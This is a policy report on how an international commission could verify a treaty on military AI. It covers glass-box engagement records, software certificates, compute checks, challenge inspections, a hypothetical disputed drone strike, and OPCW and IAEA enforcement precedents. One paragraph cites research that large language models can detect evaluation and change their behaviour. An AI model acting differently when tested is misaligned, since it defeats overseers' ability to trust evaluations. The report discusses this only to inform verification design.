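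The same idea could apply to decision-support systems, although Gubrud and Altmann did not propose this. When the software suggests a target, it would seal a file with the suggestion, the dates of the underlying images, the officer's decision and how long that decision took. For a strike like the one on the school in Minab, the file could show how old the information was and whether anyone saw a warning.

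### Reviews, tests and incident reports

A glass box helps only after an attack. To learn about weapons before they are used, a commission would depend mostly on documents. The easiest document to obtain would be a short, signed certificate for each legal review.

The state could print a hash of the software it reviewed on the certificate. Inspectors at a base could then check whether the drones there run the same version, without seeing the code. This too is an inference from Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. The drone's computer would have to report accurately which software it is running, which requires tamper-resistant hardware. Some AI chips already start only with approved software. An army at war may update its drones every few weeks, so a treaty would have to settle which updates need a new certificate.

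Inspectors could also watch tests to see whether a weapon stops when its operator tells it to and stays inside its permitted area. But the weapon may behave differently in combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how AI performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from the training data, for example when a model trained in forests has to recognise vehicles in a desert. A weapon that passed every test in northern Europe might therefore do badly in the tropics.

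Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent large language models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. This matters to a commission mainly when it examines decision-support systems, which increasingly use such models. The small image-recognition program on a drone is unlikely to detect a test, but its owners can load different software for the occasion.

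A commission would learn most about real use from incident reports, if states sent them. The Geneva text provides only for internal reports, and internal inquiries can be slow, as with the Pentagon's inquiry into Minab. A treaty could require a first notice within 30 days, giving only the place, time, type of system and suspected harm. The state could finish its own investigation later.

The secretariat would also need authority to ask questions about what it reads. The OPCW's secretariat has only limited authority of this kind. When allegations of chemical attacks came from Sudan, the Director-General told the council that the secretariat could not act on its own initiative, and left the matter to the member states. The secretariat could act in Ukraine because the government asked for help. It made three visits, and samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the convention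 forbids as a method of warfare.

### Chips and data centres

Many proposals for verifying AI treaties focus on computing power, because training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could count these buildings and chips, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. Baker's rough calculations suggest that such inspections might be no more disruptive or expensive than nuclear safeguards, as long as the rules cover only large-scale development in data centres.

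Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check what such a data centre is doing. One uses security features inside the chips, which could log their activity. Two more use separate devices, one to tap the cables between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that each could provide meaningful evidence by itself, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

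Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and similarly concluded that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. A meter inside the chip that counts its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chip companies had started in 2026, inspectors could not have relied on it before about 2031. Programs that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic have reached 95% accuracy, but in data centres with cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to disguise the work.

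These methods suit large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit theirs to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and training a model for a drone can take far less computing. For example, training an image-recognition model for a week (about 600,000 seconds) on one modern AI chip, at 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 40,000 times as many.

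| | Large language model | Model for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in training | 10²⁵ or more | About 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Chips | Thousands, for months | One, for a week |
| Electricity per day | 3,600 kWh for BLOOM, one of the largest open models of 2022 | About 17 kWh |
| Where it runs afterwards | Mostly in data centres | On a small computer in each drone |

Training the drone model uses about as much electricity as an ordinary house, so no power meter or heat-sensing satellite would pick it out. A treaty could lower its threshold to include such models, but then inspectors would have to visit every university department and games studio with a few good graphics cards. Once the model is trained, the state can copy it to ten thousand drones at no cost.

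Checks on data centres make more sense for decision-support systems that run on large models. They might eventually confirm which version of a model an army used on a given day. They would not easily reveal that the army used it to choose targets, since the same chips may be used for commercial work an hour later. A military that wanted privacy would run the model in a classified facility, which inspectors could enter only if the state agreed.

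### Evidence from outside

Satellite images can show a drone factory, a test range or a new data centre, but not what software is running. Baker and colleagues treat them, like open-source information, as a supplement to stronger methods. Investigators can learn more about the software from battlefield photographs and wreckage, but this evidence is also limited. The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, has been widely used in Ukraine, yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues can still say only that it "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting.

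People may be the best source. Whistleblowers and interviews require no new technology, and interviews led the OPCW to the missing Syrian cylinders. A military AI programme involves many engineers, some of them at private companies, and any of them might talk. How likely that is depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Syrian experts spoke after their government had fallen, and a commission cannot bring about those circumstances.

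National intelligence agencies know far more than any secretariat, and the IAEA already accepts their tips about secret sites. Inspectors then have to confirm these tips, since a government may pass on only what embarrasses its rivals. At a nuclear site, they can do this by testing a swab of dust. A commission for military AI would often have no equivalent test, so it should be slower to publish accusations that rest on intelligence alone. A state that doubts the secretariat's answers could demand an inspection, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

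### The least a commission would need

Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's inspections began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a state. A commission for military AI could likewise start with information that states might conceivably hand over now:

- **A register** of remotely operated and autonomous weapons by type and number, and of the consoles that control the larger ones. Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon, which no longer looks feasible for small drones.
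- **A certificate for each legal review**, with a hash of the software. The reviews come from the Geneva text, but the duty to report them is an inference.
- **Sealed engagement records** for large reusable drones, following Gubrud and Altmann, and sealed target files for decision-support systems.
- **Incident notices** within 30 days, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The deadline is an inference from the slowness of internal inquiries, and the channel follows Baker and colleagues.

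No published proposal gives a staff size for such a commission, but the OPCW's figures allow a rough estimate. If 30 states have sites to inspect and each receives four visits a year, the commission would make 120 visits a year. If each visit takes four inspectors three weeks, including preparation and the report, the visits would take 1,440 weeks of work, or 36 inspectors working 40 weeks a year. The commission would also need perhaps 20 software and forensic specialists, 12 analysts for the declarations and reviews, 12 people to run and protect the database, and 30 for law, languages, management and administration, for a total staff of 110.

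OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, lists an inspector's pay as about $8,727 a month. At that rate, 110 people would cost $11.5 million a year. Doubling that to cover travel, equipment and offices gives roughly €20 million. The OPCW's spending suggests a higher figure. Its 2026 verification budget comes to €158,000 per planned industry inspection, although that budget also covers work on chemical weapons. At the same rate, 120 visits would cost €19 million before any general administration, and €47 million with overheads like the OPCW's. The new body would therefore plausibly cost between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the OPCW's budget. Glass boxes would be extra, and states would presumably pay for their own.

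The commission may find it harder to hire engineers than to pay for its offices. The advertised salary is about $105,000 a year, and a leading AI company will pay a good engineer several times that. The commission could borrow specialists from national AI institutes, but most of the strong institutes belong to a few rich countries, and a state under inspection would have reason to question whether the specialists were working for the commission or for their own governments.

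## How doubts are clarified and disputes settled

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can ask it a question, have the executive council ask, or demand a challenge inspection. This procedure has short deadlines, while the separate procedure for disagreements over what the convention means has none. States have asked questions several times, but none has ever demanded a challenge inspection.

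### From a question to a special session

The steps for raising a doubt come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*:

1. **A direct question.** The state that receives it must reply within 10 days, with enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how it does so.
2. **A question through the council.** The council forwards it within 24 hours. The accused state has 10 days to reply, and the council passes the reply back within another 24 hours.
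3. **A further question.** If the reply is inadequate, the council can ask again. It may also have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information and report the facts. The group has no deadline.
4. **A special session of the council.** The states involved can take part even if they are not council members.
5. **A special session of the conference.** The state can ask for one if its doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent. A third of the members, now 65 states, must support the request.

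A state may first raise its doubts with the council, and it keeps its right to demand an inspection at any point. The two special sessions can only recommend measures.

Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers disputes over how to interpret or apply the treaty. The states concerned negotiate or choose another peaceful method. The council can offer its good offices (helping the two sides talk) and recommend a time limit. The dispute goes to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for cases between states, only if both sides agree. The council or the conference can also ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it.

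Russia claims that the conference amended the convention unlawfully by majority vote. A court could decide that question, but nobody has taken it to one. A draft treaty on superintelligence, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nonetheless models part of its dispute procedure on the convention's Article XIV.

### Replies that settle nothing

On 5 October 2021, 45 states asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent. Russia replied two days later, eight days before the deadline. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe the reply as a 235-page document that mixed official correspondence with news articles and parliamentary questions from a far-right German party. Russia also put questions to Germany, France and Sweden. In a joint statement published by the German Foreign Office, the 45 states complained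 that Russia "did not answer the simple questions posed", and they repeated the questions in November.

The Sudan case has tested more of the procedure. Sudan's army has been fighting a paramilitary force since April 2023, and the United States determined in 2025 that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024. In June 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin each asked the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain clarification from Sudan. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) shows that council members had Sudan's reply by 23 June, 19 days after the date of the first request. In July the council noted the questions and the reply, and "decided to remain seized of the matter".

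Progress then slowed. In March 2026 the United States called on Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions (*Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, 2026). In July a Sudanese national committee reported that it had found no evidence in the places it examined. The American ambassador rejected this as no substitute for independent verification, while Sudan complained that the United States had ignored its invitation to send experts (Flatoff, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, 2026). Later that month Sudan said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026).

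By September the Washington Post had published material on an alleged chlorine bomb programme. Former OPCW officials told the Emirati newspaper The National (2026) that the material looked consistent with such a programme, though one of them saw too little evidence to say whether anyone had used the bombs. The OPCW told the newspaper that it would offer further support if formally asked. On 23 November, more than 17 months after the first request, the Director-General told the conference, according to the Russian agency Sputnik, that the council was still examining the matter and that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help.

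The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) had reminded the council that only member states could break the deadlock. Sudan could have invited inspectors at any time, and the United States or any other party could have demanded a challenge inspection. Sudan also sat on the council examining it and will remain there until May 2027, when Tanzania and Tunisia replace Sudan and Rwanda, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

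### A challenge inspection hour by hour

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, sets the inspection timetable on the assumption that the accused state will try to delay.

| Latest time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General confirms receipt |
| 12 hours after the request | The council's chance to stop the inspection ends |
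| 12 hours before the team lands | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after landing | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after landing | The team reaches the site and begins watching the exits |
| 108 hours after landing | The team gets inside |
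| 84 hours after that | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |
| 20 days after the inspection | The accused state receives a draft report and can point out secrets |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

A state that uses every delay could therefore keep inspectors out for 120 hours after it learns the location, which is as much notice as an ordinary chemical plant gets before a routine visit. But the inspectors spend most of that time at the fence, where they can take air and soil samples and check lorries on their way out. They may not search people or private cars, so a driver could leave with a targeting program on a memory card.

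Once inside, the inspectors have "managed access" under the convention. The accused state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit laboratory analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, or limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. No national of the accusing or the accused state can be on the team.

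Armies can accept this kind of inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), the record of an expert workshop, reports that Britain held trial inspections at its own government sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. At least seven other countries have also held trials, including India, Pakistan and the United States.

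### Why nobody has asked for one

Deterrence is probably not the main reason that no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection plausibly prevented some violations, especially the building of large secret factories, though nobody can count them. But if deterrence were the main reason, there should have been few serious suspicions to investigate, and serious suspicions about both Iran and Syria led to no request. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government.

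States have several reasons to hold back:

- **Retaliation.** The accused may demand an inspection in return. Greengarden suggests that several states make the request together, so that none of them is an obvious target.
- **Secrets.** The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may give away a spy or an intercepted telephone line.
- **A clean report.** Inspectors may find nothing even when the accusation is true, and the accused can then claim to have been cleared.
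- **Refusal.** The convention gives the accused no right to refuse, but the inspectors cannot force their way in. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

They also disagree over whether a state must exhaust consultation before it can demand an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The European Union points out that the article encourages consultation "without prejudice" to the right to an inspection, and that negotiators softened "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The EU's reading is stronger, but an accused state could still use the dispute to stall.

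The council probably would not have blocked a challenge inspection in Syria. Greengarden counted 12 members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the air strikes of April 2018, enough to prevent the council from stopping a request. Instead of asking for an inspection, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. One was the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had found nothing suspicious five months earlier. Those inspectors worked under a special decision of the council, and Syria had delayed their first visit until more than five weeks after the OPCW gave notice. A challenge inspection would have been much faster, although a determined government might have obstructed that too.

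The main reason states do not request challenge inspections today may be that they have found a less confrontational option. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists ad hoc missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. A government that invites a technical assistance visit to its own territory does not have to accuse anyone formally. Such visits work badly when the government is itself the suspect, as in Sudan.

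The practical arrangements for challenge inspections have also deteriorated from disuse. By May 2025, 51 parties had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies they could use. The secretariat trains for these inspections every year, but a first real one might begin with a dispute over visas.

Making the step before an inspection automatic would help in a military AI regime. If a state rejected the accused state's first reply, the secretariat could send two or three experts to the accused state within a week, without a vote or a formal charge. This is an inference from the Sudanese case, where the council obtained a reply quickly but was not obliged to do anything further.

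### Private talks between two powers

The consultative commissions of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had no inspectors of their own and met without outsiders. Their advantage was privacy, which let officials discuss secret equipment and admit mistakes. The Standing Consultative Commission, for example, met in Geneva at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

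The United States and the Soviet Union settled disputes quite often in the 1970s. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old missile launchers in 1976, it admitted the delay and agreed to hold back the sea trials of new missile submarines until it had caught up. When the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos hid the silos from satellites, the United States modified the shelters. In both cases the government could correct the problem easily and did not have to confess to cheating.

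The commission could not settle the dispute over the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help to run a national missile defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet Union maintained that it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted. The two sides disagreed about the purpose of an unfinished building, each could block any conclusion, and the only real remedy was to tear down a huge and expensive radar. The United States had also made the accusation in public, which made it harder to back down quietly. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed the country's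 foreign policy.

The INF Treaty's commission failed to settle a dispute over a Russian missile, the 9M729. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014, and took the matter to the commission in 2016 and 2017. Because the commission's proceedings were private, the United States could share some intelligence there without publishing it. Russia replied that it had seen no proof. It later acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 km. It also accused the United States of violations, claiming among other things that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a banned cruise missile.

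Baker counts developing a banned type of missile among the violations that nuclear monitoring systems detected. If he meant this missile, the violation was detected but the dispute was not settled. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no neutral body could measure the missile's range. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister near Moscow, but the United States stayed away because a stationary exhibit cannot show how far a missile flies. The United States left the treaty that August. Inspecting a parked drone would have the same limitation, since it cannot show what the drone does after losing contact with its operator.

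New START's commission inherited a better record. Wasil and colleagues note that the parties had resolved their disputes under the first START treaty through diplomacy and its joint commission. The new commission also did useful routine work, such as agreeing each year on how much missile-test data to exchange, but it could do nothing if a member stayed away. Russia did not resume inspections after the pandemic and called off a session due to open in Cairo in November 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty three months later, and the commission never met again. President Putin's main reason for the suspension was Western support for Ukraine, which a commission on missiles could hardly settle.

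Private talks helped resolve ambiguities and embarrassing delays, but not violations that a government wanted to continue. For military AI, they would be most useful in the first hours after a drone strays over a border, when a quick explanation may prevent retaliation. The incident channel announced by the United States and China could serve that purpose. A dispute over whether an operator approved a strike would be harder to settle through private talks, because one side holds the record and has no neutral person to show it to.

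### Meetings, committees and experts

The Biological Weapons Convention lets any party call a formal consultative meeting. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused an American aircraft of releasing crop-destroying insects. Russia did so in 2022, with a long list of questions about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had helped to fund. The parties met in Geneva that August and September. The United States and Ukraine answered in detail and described the work as public health research. Most of the states that took a position found Russia's case unconvincing, but the meeting worked by consensus and so reached no conclusion. Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, three members voted against, and ten abstained.

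The meeting got the accused to explain themselves in front of other governments, which has some value. But with nobody to establish the facts, it also let Russia publicize an accusation that it did not have to prove. The Chemical Weapons Convention has some protection against this. After a challenge inspection, the council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one, and may also consider making the accuser pay part of the cost.

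Parties to the Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, take a gentler approach. In 2014 they created a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of the convention's president and four other states. When someone alleges that a party has laid mines, the committee talks with that government, asks what it is doing to investigate, and reports to the annual meeting. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its troops had laid mines in 2011, and the committee later followed up on the investigation Yemen had promised. It has also asked Ukraine about mines around the city of Izium.

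This approach keeps governments talking and gives them a way to admit a violation by their own soldiers without being put on trial. But it relies on the accused government to investigate, and a war can delay that for years. No party has ever invoked the convention's formal procedure, under which a majority of the parties can send up to nine experts to find the facts.

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has the expertise that the mine committee lacks, since its members include lawyers, doctors and military specialists. It was set up in 1991 but did not carry out a mission until 2017, after an explosion in eastern Ukraine killed a paramedic on patrol with observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE, rather than a state, requested the mission. The investigators concluded that the vehicle had hit an anti-vehicle mine and that the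 patrol was probably not the intended target. Their mandate did not include identifying who had laid the mine.

Two rules help explain why states rarely turn to this commission. It can investigate only if both sides have accepted its authority, either in advance or for the case at hand. More than 70 states have done so in advance, but the United States and Israel have not, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. The commission also cannot publish its findings unless all parties to the conflict ask it to. An accuser therefore risks waiting months for a report that the accused can keep secret. A treaty on military AI could use the same kind of panel, but every party would have to accept its authority on joining, and at least a summary of each report would have to be public.

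### A disputed drone strike

Suppose two states fighting over their border both belong to a treaty on military AI. At 09:17 one morning, a missile from a large reusable drone kills nine people at a vegetable market. One state alleges that the other's drone chose the target itself. The accused state replies that an operator approved the attack.

The deadlines in the timetable below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention where possible. Unless a source is named, everything else in this case is an inference from the precedents.

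| Day | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The accuser files a complaint with its evidence | Convention |
| 1 | The commission forwards it, and the accused state must preserve all records | 24 hours in the convention; the duty to preserve is inferred |
| 11 | The accused state replies that an operator approved the attack | 10 days in the convention |
| 12 | The accuser receives the reply and finds it inadequate | 24 hours in the convention |
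| 15 | The accuser asks for an inquiry, which goes ahead unless 28 of the 41 council members vote to stop it | Inferred |
| 20 | Investigators enter the drone's base | Up to 120 hours in the convention |
| 24 | They leave | 84 hours in the convention |
| 44 | The accused state receives a draft report | 20 days in the convention |
| 54 | The investigators submit the final report | 30 days in the convention |
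| 60 | The council votes on a finding | Inferred |

The accused state's first-day duty matters most, because a state can delete a file in a second. If the drone and its console hash their records, the state should send the commission those hashes within 24 hours of receiving the complaint, even if the next routine collection is months away. After that, it could not alter the video undetected. Software tests may take longer than chemical ones, so the investigators should be able to extend their work once by perhaps 60 days.

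#### Evidence

The accuser can supply missile fragments with serial numbers, hospital records and videos from bystanders' phones. Its army was also jamming radio signals near the market, starting at 09:15:10 according to its log. The accused state holds the rest of the evidence: the console's record, the drone's data, the written mission order with its limits on area and targets, the legal review certificate, and the operator.

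The console's record shows that the operator approved an attack on a military truck at 09:14:40, and its hash matches. But the drone's data show that the launch came at 09:17:02, 142 seconds later. In the meantime, jamming had cut the link and the truck had driven under some trees. The drone then fired at a delivery van 600 metres away. The accused state's reply was true, but the operator had approved a different target.

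Next, the investigators need to know why the drone switched. They can load its software onto an identical computer, feed in the recorded sensor data and see whether it chooses the van again. They should repeat this many times, since a neural network can give slightly different results from the same input. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that verification has to control. The investigators also find that the software's hash differs from the one on the review certificate. An update three weeks earlier had allowed the drone to look for a new target after losing its link, and nobody had reviewed the change.

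#### Secrecy

Managed access would need changing for this kind of inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state log off its computers because inspectors are looking for chemicals, and it protects information "not related to chemical weapons". In a dispute over a drone, the secret information on the computer may be the evidence inspectors need.

The accused state could instead keep the software and the data in a sealed room at its own base. The investigators would bring no devices and take away only written answers to agreed questions, such as whether the drone changed targets and whether a person approved the change. The state could blur parts of the video that show a sensor's range or an operator's face, as long as one investigator saw the original. As in a challenge inspection, the team would include no nationals of either side, the details would stay in a protected appendix,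 and the accused state could ask for deletions before publication. The team should decide on those requests, because otherwise the state could delete the finding.

#### Burden of proof

The accuser should have to show that the attack happened, that the accused state's weapon probably carried it out, and that there is some reason to doubt human control. It should not have to prove that no human was in control, because it has no access to the console. On day 0 the 142-second gap is not yet known, but the jamming log would be enough reason for doubt.

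The accused state would then have to produce its records. A precedent is the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania alone controlled the area. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume the state was hiding a more serious one. The state should be able to rebut that presumption, because equipment does get destroyed in war. The presumption would still be milder than the Iran deal's snapback, which brought sanctions back unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

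The standard of proof should rise with the seriousness of the finding. "Reasonable grounds", the standard the OPCW's investigators used to attribute attacks in Syria, would be enough to find that a state had failed to keep or produce a record. A finding that a state had deliberately let a weapon attack without human control should need clear and convincing evidence, which makes other explanations hard to believe, not just less likely.

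#### Breach, accident or lawful error

Nine people die in every version of this case, but their deaths do not determine the finding. Under the law of war, commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a machine can fail even when everyone has done their duty. Assuming the treaty makes human control a duty in its own right, small changes in the facts would change the finding.

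| What the investigators establish | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The state installed the retargeting update without a review, as in this case | Breach of the duties on review and human control | The state chose to let the drone pick a new target |
| A reviewed and properly tested drone switched targets because of an unknown fault | Accident | The drone was designed to abort, and the state could not have foreseen the fault |
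| The same fault causes a second strike after the state has learned of it | Breach | The state kept using a weapon that it knew to be defective |
| The operator watched the van for 90 seconds and reasonably mistook its crates for ammunition | Lawful error | A person made a careful decision that turned out to be wrong |
| The operator approved the van within a second, without looking at the picture | Breach of the duty of human control | The approval was only a formality |
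| The operator recognised the market and ordered the attack anyway | Serious violation of the law of war | Human control makes a deliberate attack on civilians no less unlawful |
| The drone was shot down later and no record survives | Not established, or a breach of the duty to keep records | The result depends on whether the state could have saved the data |

The accused state would probably blame the jamming. That defence should fail in the first version, because jamming is routine in modern war and the state wrote its update to deal with it. The defence would be stronger if the drone had been designed to abort when it lost contact and the jamming had caused a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed.

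An accident or a lawful error should still have consequences. The state would have to explain what went wrong, correct the fault and tell the commission when it had done so. Treating every malfunction as a crime would give the state a strong reason to hide or destroy the record.

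## What follows a finding of violation

Suppose the council finds that the state whose drone killed nine people at a market broke its duties on review and human control. The council can tell that state to remove the unreviewed update but cannot force it to comply. The IAEA cannot punish violators either, as Wasil and colleagues point out, so what happens after a finding depends on what other governments are willing to do.

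### From a request to the Security Council

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's rules between them offer six responses:

1. **A request to correct the violation.** The executive council sets a deadline.
2. **Publicity.** The council informs all the parties, or the secretariat publishes its findings.
3. **Loss of rights.** If the state misses the deadline, the OPCW's conference can suspend its rights on the council's recommendation. The state keeps all its duties.
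4. **Loss of technical help.** In 2007 the IAEA's Board cut back 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects in Iran. When the Board stopped most aid to North Korea in 1994, North Korea left the agency within days.
5. **Collective measures.** The OPCW's conference can recommend that members act together, for example by refusing to sell the violator certain equipment. Each government decides whether to follow the recommendation.
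6. **Referral to the Security Council.** The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. It needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto the decision.

The OPCW and the UN tried all of these against Syria except a cut in technical help.

### Syria

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta district outside Damascus. Syria then agreed, under pressure from Russia and the United States, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It acceded on 14 September. Two weeks later the Security Council made the destruction plan binding and decided it would impose measures if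 anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again.

Chlorine attacks began within months. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint OPCW and UN investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia and China vetoed sanctions after the first findings. Over four weeks, Russia then vetoed three proposals to extend the investigation, which ended in November 2017.

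The OPCW's investigation team, created in June 2018, reported in April 2020 on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the team found that a jet from the Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb on 24 March and again on 30 March, and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital on 25 March. The attacks affected at least 106 people. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

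In July 2020 the council responded to these findings by giving Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, so in April 2021 the conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office in the OPCW. Newsday reports that no member state had received this penalty before. Abdulghany notes that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. It also still had to accept inspections.

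In November 2023 the conference added collective measures to restrict transfers that could help Syria's chemical weapons programme. The UAE Mission to the UN called the decision unprecedented and argued that the OPCW should remain a technical body and work by consensus.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Security Council | Create the joint investigation | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
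| February 2017 | Security Council | Sanctions on Syria | 9 | 3 | 3 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the investigation by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| June 2018 | OPCW conference | Power to name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 27 | Adopted |
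| July 2020 | OPCW council | 90-day deadline for Syria | 29 | 3 | 9 | Adopted |
| April 2021 | OPCW conference | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Adopted |
| November 2023 | OPCW conference | Collective measures | 69 | 10 | 45 | Adopted |

The Assad government fell in December 2024, after what the OPCW's council later called "more than 11 years of obstruction" in *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). In February 2025 the new authorities accepted all of the OPCW's mandates, including the one to name perpetrators. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the authorities handed over dozens of boxes of documents and that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Syria amended its declaration in June.

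The council restored Syria's rights in July, although the Director-General had reported in May that Syria had not completed any of the three measures from 2020. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the OPCW's first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Much work remains, and Abdulghany cites an estimate that it will need an extra €12.3 million in 2027.

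Restoring the rights early was probably sensible, because the new government had inherited the violation and many of the unresolved questions may take years to answer. But the decision also weakened the original condition. Whatever the OPCW says about precedent, another suspended state could now ask for its vote back in return for cooperating, before fully meeting that condition.

### Iran and the snapback

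The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed four rounds of sanctions by 2010, with Russia and China in favour each time. American and European sanctions on oil and banking hurt Iran more than the Council's did. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than a million by 2013.

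Under the deal of July 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure, known as snapback, that made the return of the old sanctions the default:

1. A party that suspected a violation took it to a joint commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it.
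2. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion, either at the same time or instead.
3. The joint commission had five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaint was still unresolved, the complainant could notify the Security Council.
5. The old UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief.

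The full procedure took about 65 days. Any permanent member that wanted sanctions restored could veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the veto worked against the accused state instead of protecting it.

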